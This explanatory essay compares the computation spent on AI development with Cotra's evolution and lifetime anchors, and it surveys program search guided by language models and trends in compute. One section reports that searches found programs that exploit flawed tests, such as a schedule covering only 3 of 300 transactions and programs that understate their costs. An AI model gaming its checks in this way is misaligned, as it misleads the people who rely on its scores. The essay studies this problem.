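If engineers already had a learner as good as a newborn child, only the inner learning would remain. Cotra's lifetime anchor is an estimate of the computation this learning takes. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times larger, and the difference is roughly the computation that evolution used for the outer search.

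Cotra thought 10^24 was too low for AI and multiplied it by about 1,000, for a median of 10^27. Evolution has already built a great deal into human babies, such as a feel for faces and the structure of language. AI systems also need far more experience. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra then raised the median to about 10^28, because companies could already afford the lower amounts in 2020 and none had produced a transformative model.

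### Automating the outer search

AutoML-Zero searches for programs that can learn, building them from 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, with no ready-made networks or gradients. Each candidate program has three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions, and one uses the right answer to change the memory. To evaluate a candidate, the computer trains it on some examples and tests it on others.

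Real and colleagues first measured how rare good learning programs were. For the easy task of fitting a straight-line relationship, they generated random programs with only the necessary operations and the right number of instructions. About one in 10^7 did better than a standard hand-written method, so finding one took about 23 bits of selection. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient as random search. On harder tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits, and evolutionary search had a much larger advantage. When the relationship was nonlinear, random search found nothing.

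An outer search has to test its candidates on many tasks to favor learners over finished solutions. Real and colleagues generated data from small neural networks with random weights and evolved programs to predict it. When the data came from only one network, the best program contained that network's weights. No fixed set of weights would work for data from as many as 100 different networks, so evolution then produced a program that used backpropagation to learn the weights for each task.

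In a larger experiment, the populations began with empty programs, which had to evolve to distinguish two kinds of object in small images. On the original images, the best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7% for a linear method. The search had rediscovered several techniques that researchers use, such as averaging weights over the course of training.

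This search ran 10,000 processes, each on one processor core, and such runs took five days. At 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, it could have searched between 10^13 and 4 × 10^13 programs. If a core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, the total is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train Pythia 31M.

The search took little compute because the programs were tiny and people had made several of the important choices. Real and colleagues supplied operations on whole tables of numbers and a procedure that alternated between predicting and learning. Some techniques used by the best image systems could not be written in their programs. The evolutionary search also had to find each layer of a network separately, because the programs had no loops. The experiment shows that an outer search can find backpropagation in a space designed for learning programs, but it gives little evidence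 about how much compute it would take to find a much better learner than existing ones.

Later projects kept more of the human design and searched for better learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found a rule by training on toy environments, and the rule also worked reasonably well on Atari games. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) evolved formulas for the error that a learner should reduce. The search could start from scratch or from a human-written formula.

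DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, uses gradients for the outer search too. A neural network called the meta-network provides the learning rule for a large population of game-playing agents. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents learn badly at first. The system measures how well they perform after using the rule, then calculates how to change each of the meta-network's weights so that they learn better. Repeating this over many rounds improves the rule.

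The DeepMind team developed a rule on 57 Atari games and then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on two other collections of games. A second version, developed on 103 environments, was also tested on games outside that set, including the puzzle game *Sokoban*. The rules matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several difficult benchmarks. Performance improved as the team added more varied environments, and the rules also worked for agents that had more weights and trained on more data than the agents used to develop the rules.

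This kind of outer search can take a lot of computation, because many agents have to learn before the meta-network gets useful feedback. The DeepMind team built software that could handle hundreds of agents in parallel, and saved computation by doing some arithmetic at lower precision. People still chose the games, the agents' networks and the measure of success. As Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, researchers had done little to compare kinds of outer search, such as evolution and asking a language model to propose code.

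### Who will design the learner

The AI researcher Jeff Clune thinks automatic search should do much more of this work. Quanta Magazine reports his argument that most researchers are designing the building blocks of an intelligent machine by hand, with no clear plan for combining them. Algorithms could instead design both the networks and the environments they learn in. Clune expects this to be the fastest route to general intelligence.

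Clune, Stanley and colleagues built a small version called POET, which evolves two-legged simulated robots together with obstacle courses. One robot learned to cross flat ground while dragging a knee. POET then moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to flat ground, it was much faster than before. No designer had to work out that practice on stumps would help the robot on flat ground. Clune wants to automate this kind of choice.

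The researcher Steven Byrnes, by contrast, argued in 2021 that people will write the main learning algorithm themselves, as they wrote backpropagation, and leave only some of the details to automatic search. The finished system will still learn most of what it knows from data. On this view, evolution is a poor model of the whole process, because engineers design most of what the outer search would otherwise have to find.

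The compute requirements support Byrnes's view when each candidate needs a long time to show what it can learn. If a full test takes 10^24 FLOP, as in the lifetime anchor, testing 1,000 learners takes 10^27 FLOP. Testing the 10^13 programs that AutoML-Zero may have gone through would take 10^37 FLOP, only a factor of 10,000 less than the evolution anchor. People can avoid most of these tests by working out why a learner failed.

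Clune's approach can work with a feasible amount of computation if short tests predict long-term success. AutoML-Zero's best program also worked on images with more detail than the ones it evolved on, and DiscoRL's rules carried over to unfamiliar games and larger agents. These results are encouraging for parts of a learner whose effects show up quickly, such as a rule for changing weights. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since two learners could perform equally well for an hour and very differently after ten years of experience.

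Existing systems fit Byrnes's account better. People designed the Transformer and chose to train it to predict text, while gradient descent set its weights. Even AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL started from learning procedures that people had laid out. Clune could still be right about automation if AI systems learn to do the engineers' work, because they could then use what people already know to propose new learners instead of evolving them from random changes.

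## Search guided by what a model already knows

AI systems have begun to do some of the engineers' work. A large language model has learned from a lot of code and mathematics, so the programs and proofs it proposes are far more likely to work than random strings. The search therefore takes fewer tries, just as finding a particular word takes fewer tries if you guess from a list of real words rather than from random strings of letters.

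### How a language model proposes programs

In this kind of program search, a language model does the job that mutation does in evolution. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, describe the loop that most such systems use:

1. Keep an archive of the programs tested so far, with their scores.
2. Pick a good program from the archive as the parent.
3. Write a prompt containing the task, the parent, a few other programs and their test results.
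4. Have the model write a changed version of the parent.
5. Run the new program through an automatic test, which returns a score and often error messages.
6. Add the program to the archive and go back to step 2.

A standard task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Chen and colleagues' system started from a program that reached a sum of 0.96 and improved it to 2.635996, a new record. An expensive model suggested strategies, and a cheaper one wrote and corrected the code. The models cost $1.68 to run, and another pair of models reached almost the same sum for $0.55.

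Random changes usually break a program, but most programs that a language model writes run. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had a model write 8,000 programs for a difficult planning task, giving it only the task description. Even on this task, 4,898 of the programs ran well enough to get a score.

A model can also work out why a program failed, as Turing hoped his experimenter would. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, measured how often a model could repair a program that worked on only some of its test cases. When the model saw the result, running time and error messages for each case, its next version worked on every case 52% of the time. This fell to 36% when the model saw only the total score and the number of cases that worked, so a model can often find the fault just by reading the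 program. Withholding the details also lowered the final scores of the searches, but by too little to rule out chance.

### Fewer tries, but not always less computation

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that it went through about two million programs to find one mathematical construction. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit whole collections of code rather than short fragments. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% and set new records on about 20%. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaEvolve among the systems that may need thousands of tests to make real progress on a hard task. They gave their own system 800 tests per mathematical task.

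Smith built an agent that followed the scientific method. It had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write a program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. Its task was to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to.

| System | Task | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | One mathematical construction | about 2,000,000 programs |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Hard optimisation problems | thousands of programs |
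| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | Several optimisation tasks | as few as 150 programs |
| TurboEvolve (2026) | Mathematical problems | 800 programs |
| The Little Scientist (2026) | Patterns in DNA | about 2,100 model calls, about 300 tested programs |

Two million tries correspond to about 21 bits of selection, and 150 tries to about 7. This doesn't show that better models reduced the selection needed by 14 bits, because the systems worked on different tasks and from different starting points. Xu and colleagues point out that, for one set of programming contests, ShinkaEvolve started with programs that another AI system had written.

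The number of programs tested can also fall much faster than the cost. FunSearch's two million programs cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. Smith's agent tested about 300, several thousand times fewer, but still cost a few hundred dollars because choosing each program took far more computation. It used 229 million tokens, including those spent while Smith was still developing the system, or about 760,000 per tested program.

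### How much the evolutionary loop adds

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that having a model write each program independently sometimes works as well as evolving the programs. A comparison shows what evolving them adds only if both methods get the same budget, and the result can depend on how that budget is measured.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 separate starts of 200 rounds each. They used the logs to calculate how well each system would have done with fewer starts or rounds. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, a system called EvoX came last with one start but first with forty. On another task, with a limit of about 800 programs, EvoX got its best results from 4 starts of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, got its best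 from 36 starts of 22 rounds. Researchers often compare systems using a single start, so they can easily misjudge which one is better.

Counting programs also hides differences in how many tokens each one takes. Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary system used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for each new program, because its prompts included earlier programs, while a program generated independently took 4,000 to 6,000. A budget of 30 million tokens is therefore enough for about 1,100 programs at 27,000 tokens each, or 6,000 independent ones at 5,000 each.

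With equal numbers of tokens, evolution did at most 5% better than independent sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. In the other three, it did 23% to 28% better. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Good solutions to this problem seem to come from a long series of improvements.

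A lead of 5% or less can still matter. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary systems won by 4%, or about 0.1 in the total of the radii. The best packings in Chen and colleagues' comparison differ by only about 0.00001, so a result 4% below them is far from a record. Independent sampling had stopped improving on this task, and doubling the number of samples did not help. Evolution may therefore be needed to set a record, even if someone who needs a decent program quickly may do better without it.

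Xu and colleagues compared more search methods on 40 programming contest problems, giving each method the same budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, per problem. Some methods wrote independent programs, some used an archive, and some refined one program at a time using its test results.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 96 | 1,426 |
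| Archive, in a version of ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| Refinement, with each attempt starting from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| Refinement, with most attempts starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Refinement did best, and where the attempts started made no clear difference. The archive took up so much of each prompt that the search could test only a few programs. That was only part of the problem. With twice as many tokens, it tested more programs than the refinement search that built on the best program, yet it still scored 108 points lower in a related comparison. Xu and colleagues had to adapt ShinkaEvolve to their set-up, so the original might do better. Refinement's lead over independent programs was smaller and less certain on other benchmarks and with other models.

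Keeping earlier improvements matters most when the test contains information that the model lacks. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches for better prompts and programs. Some searches always edited the best candidate so far, while others edited the original each time. With equal numbers of tests, editing the best candidate raised accuracy on new examples by an average of about 24 percentage points across seven tasks.

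One of their additional tasks shows why. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, but it could learn the category names only from feedback on its mistakes, four mistakes at a time. A search that always went back to the original prompt kept seeing the same four mistakes, so it learned only four names and reached 32% accuracy, close to the one third possible with four of the 12 categories. A search that kept its earlier edits could add new names each round, and it reached 86% once the model was instructed to copy facts from the feedback. Yang and Shi built most of their main tasks to require this kind of learning, so the average gain would probably be smaller on ordinary programming problems.

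Smith's DNA task seems to be at the other extreme. The agent produced a program that beat a standard tool at telling real binding sequences from decoys, and ran 11 times as fast. Smith then tested ten versions of the agent, most of which left out part of the method, and compared each with the best of 15 independent programs from the same model. Seven did no better. The full version did worse, despite using seven to eight times as many tokens. On real data, the best programs from the full version, the simplest version and independent sampling had almost identical scores.

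Smith concludes that such agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". This is too strong as a general claim, since it rests on one model and one main task, and Yang and Shi's searches found category names that the model could not have known. But it explains why Smith's agent needed so few tries. The model was already likely to write a good program, and the scientific method added little.

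### Programs that exploit the test

Automatic tests can have flaws, and a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find them. In one of the tasks used by Oved and colleagues, a program has to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The test checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that the schedule included all of them. A system called AdaEvolve produced a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 and got an excellent score because such a short schedule finished quickly.

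This program made AdaEvolve look 5.06 times as good as independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and rejected incomplete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. This audit changed the results far more than switching from counting programs to counting tokens, which lowered evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%.

Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found such an extreme exploit, but anyone who did all 40 and kept the highest-scoring program would have ended up with an exploit. Selection also spreads exploits within a run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs from one run all used the same one.

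Checking for missing work doesn't catch every exploit. In the task about sending data between computers, the test calculated the cost of a plan from prices that the program supplied, so a program could deliver all the data and report a fraction of the true cost. Even the record circle packing exploits its test, because the program enlarges some circles slightly, within the margin of error the test allows.

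Smith's agents learned to do well on 15 artificial datasets in ways that hurt their performance on real ones. In one run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the artificial data kept improving. This also happened without repeated editing. One of Smith's pools of independent programs contained a program that scored very well on the artificial data and badly on real data. The more programs Smith drew from that pool, the more likely this one was to score highest on the artificial data, so a larger search gave a worse result on real data.

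### Testing beliefs as well as programs

Most of these systems learn which programs score well, but they don't check their explanations of why. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRAPO*, built a system that does. It is meant for tasks where each full test is expensive, such as training another model. Before each full test, it goes through these steps:

1. Several language model agents each state a hypothesis about what limits the current program, suggest changes and forecast their scores.
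2. The system records the forecasts so that nobody can alter them later.
3. It tries some of the changes in pilot experiments, which are cheaper versions of the full test.
4. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that forecast the pilot results well, and the agents revise their hypotheses.
5. The agents write new programs and forecast their scores, and the system runs the full test on the one with the largest expected improvement.

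The weights follow Bayes' rule. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a change has an 80% chance of helping under the first and a 20% chance under the second. If the pilot shows that the change helps, the first hypothesis becomes four times as likely as the second. The system also reserves some weight for explanations that no agent has thought of.

With ten full tests, BRAPO scored higher than ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve on all four tasks, two of which involved training a model. The pilots also improved BRAPO's forecasts, whose logarithmic score rose by an average of 0.65 bits over 51 full tests. This means the later forecasts typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as the earlier ones.

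The benefit of the stated beliefs is harder to isolate. Yu and colleagues also tested a version without hypotheses or pilots. On a logic task called MaxSAT, it scored 0.771, compared with 0.815 for the full system and 0.617 for both rivals, so most of the lead came from other parts of the system. Some of the remaining advantage may come from extra testing, because the full system's pilots didn't count towards the ten tests. The study also ran only three searches per task.

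In Smith's study, making the agent predict its scores brought no measurable benefit. The actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. The results may differ from BRAPO's because Smith's agent only wrote down its predictions and reread them later, while BRAPO uses fixed rules to turn forecasts into decisions. Testing beliefs is also more valuable when a full test takes a lot of resources, and Smith's tests took few.

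### Choosing experiments in AI research

Choosing which experiment to run is a large part of AI research, and it determines how much computation the outer search uses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems make this choice on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts.

To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, the system under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one graphics processor (GPU) for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

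The benchmark compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 GPU hours and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The benchmark used 24 experts in total, with at least two on each task, so the model competed with the best of a few attempts at each task rather than the best of 24.

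A factor of 2.3 is only about a third of an order of magnitude, tiny compared with the savings from gradients or cumulative selection. But the experts already knew a lot about which experiments were worth trying, so most of the possible savings had been made before the comparison began.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because a small improvement in the result can then look like a large improvement in efficiency. For example, if each doubling of computing time adds two points, a researcher who is always two points ahead needs half the time to reach any given score, and one who is four points ahead needs a quarter.

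Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so the results may overstate how well AI systems would do at research in general. The tasks also come with a fixed problem, while researchers have to decide which problems are worth studying. That kind of judgment is difficult even to score. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal experienced researchers preferred, and estimates that human researchers agree with those labels only 77% of the time.

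### Mathematical problems with one prompt each

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they reported progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%, counting partial progress as success. Most problems got only a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

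A blind search through all possible proofs, like the one in Hutter's algorithm, would take far too long here. A model that has learned how mathematicians construct proofs can skip almost all of the candidates.

However, a single prompt can cover many candidates. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. In that time a model can try many approaches and drop the ones that fail. Most of the search now happens within the model's reasoning, so the number of prompts understates how much searching was done.

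The success rate also doesn't show how much additional prompts would help. If the model had a 9% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, prompting it 11 more times on each unsolved problem would solve about two thirds of them. If it always solved the problems within its ability and never solved the others, more prompts would solve none. The truth is probably in between, with a few unsolved problems that the model could solve with some luck and many that it can't yet solve.

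In an earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Like Turing's estimate, the figure leaves out discarded work. In the October release, there were about ten times as many failures as successes. If OpenAI's estimate of three hours covers only the successful attempts, and failed ones took as long, then each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

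### The cost of testing and training

Mathematics suits this kind of search because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, and it is very hard to get a wrong proof past the check. OpenAI's model wrote its ten earlier proofs in Lean as well, so nobody had to rely on a judge's impression of whether they were right.

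General intelligence has no comparable test. A language model can propose new designs for a learner and may need far fewer tries than evolution, but someone still has to train each design and find out what it can do. If each full test takes as much computation as Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP, then testing ten designs takes 10^25 FLOP, and the total can't fall below 10^24 without a shorter test. BRAPO's pilots are one way to shorten tests, but they only work if their results predict those of the full test. A short test of intelligence might also have flaws like those in the scheduling task, and they could be much harder to notice.

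All of these counts also start with a model already trained, mostly on text written by people. That training may add little to the computation needed for any one program or proof, because it can be spread over every search the model performs. But a comparison with evolution has to include the training, because evolution had no such model to start from.

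## What AI development has spent compared with evolution

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations (FLOP). In Cotra's estimate, all the animals alive at any one time perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so they do as many calculations as this run in about 94 seconds. Her total for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is about 10^14 times as large as the run.

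The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be far off without changing the comparison much. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI prefers to count a run's operations or work from its hardware, but sometimes has only the model's benchmark scores. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, the widest margin Epoch AI gives, the run would match between 3 seconds and 49 minutes of evolution.

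A larger run may exist, because about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest. But the best models don't always come from the largest runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP (equivalent to 10 seconds of evolution), including reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only most of the 2026 models.

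### All the AI chips in the world

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, 20 million H100s could perform about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or 1/250 of the rate Cotra gives for animals. In a year they could perform about 1.2 × 10^30 operations, which animals would perform in 35 hours.

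Actual use is lower because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips by their specifications on paper, and some delivered chips aren't running yet. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were working at the end of 2025. Much of this capacity also isn't used to find better models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total. These developers also use much of their compute to answer customers' questions.

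AI computing capacity is growing so fast that the earlier years add little to the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Even if every AI chip had run at full speed since the day it was sold, the total by the end of 2026 would be under 10^31 FLOP, equivalent to less than 12 days of evolution.

At 2.6-fold growth a year, AI chips would match the animals' 10^25 FLOP/s in late 2031. They would then need about 300 million years (10^16 seconds) to perform 10^41 FLOP at that speed. The growth may not last until 2031. Epoch AI expects annual investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

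### Experiments and abandoned runs

Cotra's total for evolution counts every animal, including those that died young and those whose species left no descendants. A fair total for AI development has to count failures too, since developers don't know which training methods work until they try them. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies need experiments to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit to a large training run.

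Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of research compute spending went to the final training runs of released models at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies had disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
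|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments of various sizes, computer-generated training data, basic research and models they never released. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

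These are shares of money, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs. If developing GPT-6 Astra took ten times the FLOP of its final run, OpenAI used about 10^28 FLOP in total, equivalent to 16 minutes of evolution.

Experiments can now be as large as the final training runs of a few years ago. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs a month the size of the one that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

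| What it counts | FLOP | Time at 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026, each | up to 10^26 | up to 10 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, final run | 9.4 × 10^26 | 94 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra with experiments, if they make the total ten times larger | about 10^28 | 16 minutes |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025, one year at top speed | 1.2 × 10^30 | 35 hours |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2026, since their sale, at top speed | under 10^31 | under 12 days |
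| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 10^16 seconds |

AI development also uses far less compute for outer search, relative to learning, than evolution did. Evolution's outer search took 10^17 times as much computation as one person's learning. Even if all the computation AI chips have ever done counted as outer search, it would be only about 10,000 times that of GPT-6 Astra's final run. People decide what to try, and FLOP counts leave out the thinking this takes.

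Finding a method also costs more than repeating it. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what works could match the result for a fraction of the price. They therefore expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

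### What the compute has bought

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

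A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. At that rate, a model would finish a project of five such tasks in a row without help only about 3% of the time. METR's tasks with checkable answers are also tidier than ordinary work, where people have to find out what is wanted and notice when the instructions don't make sense.

Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. So the strongest public models can make progress on open mathematical problems and, in TasteVal, choose experiments more efficiently than experts, but they don't yet meet one research organisation's standard for its employees.

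People also need much less computation than AI models to become useful. GPT-6 Astra's final run used as much computation as 940 human brains do in 32 years, by Cotra's estimate of how much the brain does. This comparison leaves out that the model knows more subjects than any person and can work as thousands of copies. But a person can learn a new job by doing it for a few months.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

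Cotra's forecast gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. By February 2026 these dates looked too late. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that most estimates for human-level AI then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 as early as 2022.

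Most of the forecast's error came from underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a method that needs half as much compute counts as a doubling. Alexander draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. The forecast assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that amounts to growth by a factor of 140,000 instead of 600.

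Actual compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which happens to match the forecast's growth rate for compute and efficiency combined. Methods also became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so the actual combined growth was a factor of about 10.7 a year. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by only about 30% a year. Correcting that assumption alone would have raised the forecast's growth rate from 3.6 to about 8.3. Much of the remaining gap comes from companies training their models for longer, which the forecast ignored.

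Cotra had based her assumption mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 70% a year, but Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought progress would be easier on a narrow, well-defined test than in developing transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research suggests the opposite, because researchers had already found the easy improvements at AlexNet's level and had more left to find at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

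When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model predicted human-level AI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from one bad input. The prediction is weak evidence for that so far, because it only matches what people now expect, and those people are looking at the same growth in compute.

The forecast's record is also very weak evidence about the evolution anchor. Alexander notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days. It would therefore have been about as wrong with a quite different figure for evolution.

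Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* shared a different objection, from a comment by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra meant her estimates to apply to the methods of 2020. To judge how those methods compared with the brain, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these examples have nothing to do with AI methods in 2020, so they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If methods become three times as efficient every year, getting the starting point wrong by 20 years changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Alexander found the point new and asked whether everyone had missed it. It seems a serious problem for the anchors based on the brain, and changing the assumed growth rates can't fix it.

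If the anchors are taken at face value, AI development has passed the lowest one. After six years of threefold annual improvement, one FLOP does as much as about 700 did in 2020. GPT-6 Astra's final run is therefore equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020, well above the 10^28 that Cotra settled on for an AI system that learns about as efficiently as a child. It is still below her figures for a brain-sized network with quick feedback, which published summaries give as 10^30 or about 10^32, and 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

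METR's results also bear on the delay before feedback in Cotra's brain-sized anchors. This delay can differ from the length of the tasks that the model can do, although Alexander treats them as the same. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and models that start this way now complete tasks that take a person more than a day, after further training on problems that are mostly much shorter than a career. If this continues, AI systems may be able to run projects lasting years without training that gives feedback only after years, and the anchors that require more compute would be too high.

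### Better methods as a saving in search cost

Researchers call the growing efficiency of methods algorithmic progress. They usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it is the nearest thing to a measurement of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom could only guess at. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the saving since 2020 is just under three orders of magnitude. This comes on top of the much larger savings from cumulative selection and gradients, which the networks of 2020 already had.

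People disagree about how much of AI's improvement comes from better methods. Based on the growth rates in Alexander's article, better methods account for a little under half of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, and additional compute accounts for the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from better methods at perhaps 60% to 80%. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

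One reason for the disagreement is the choice of starting point. If the first model to reach some level was trained wastefully, the next one to match it seems to show a great advance in methods, even though its developers may have used techniques that were already common elsewhere. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be such a starting point. According to Transformer, it trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' methods.

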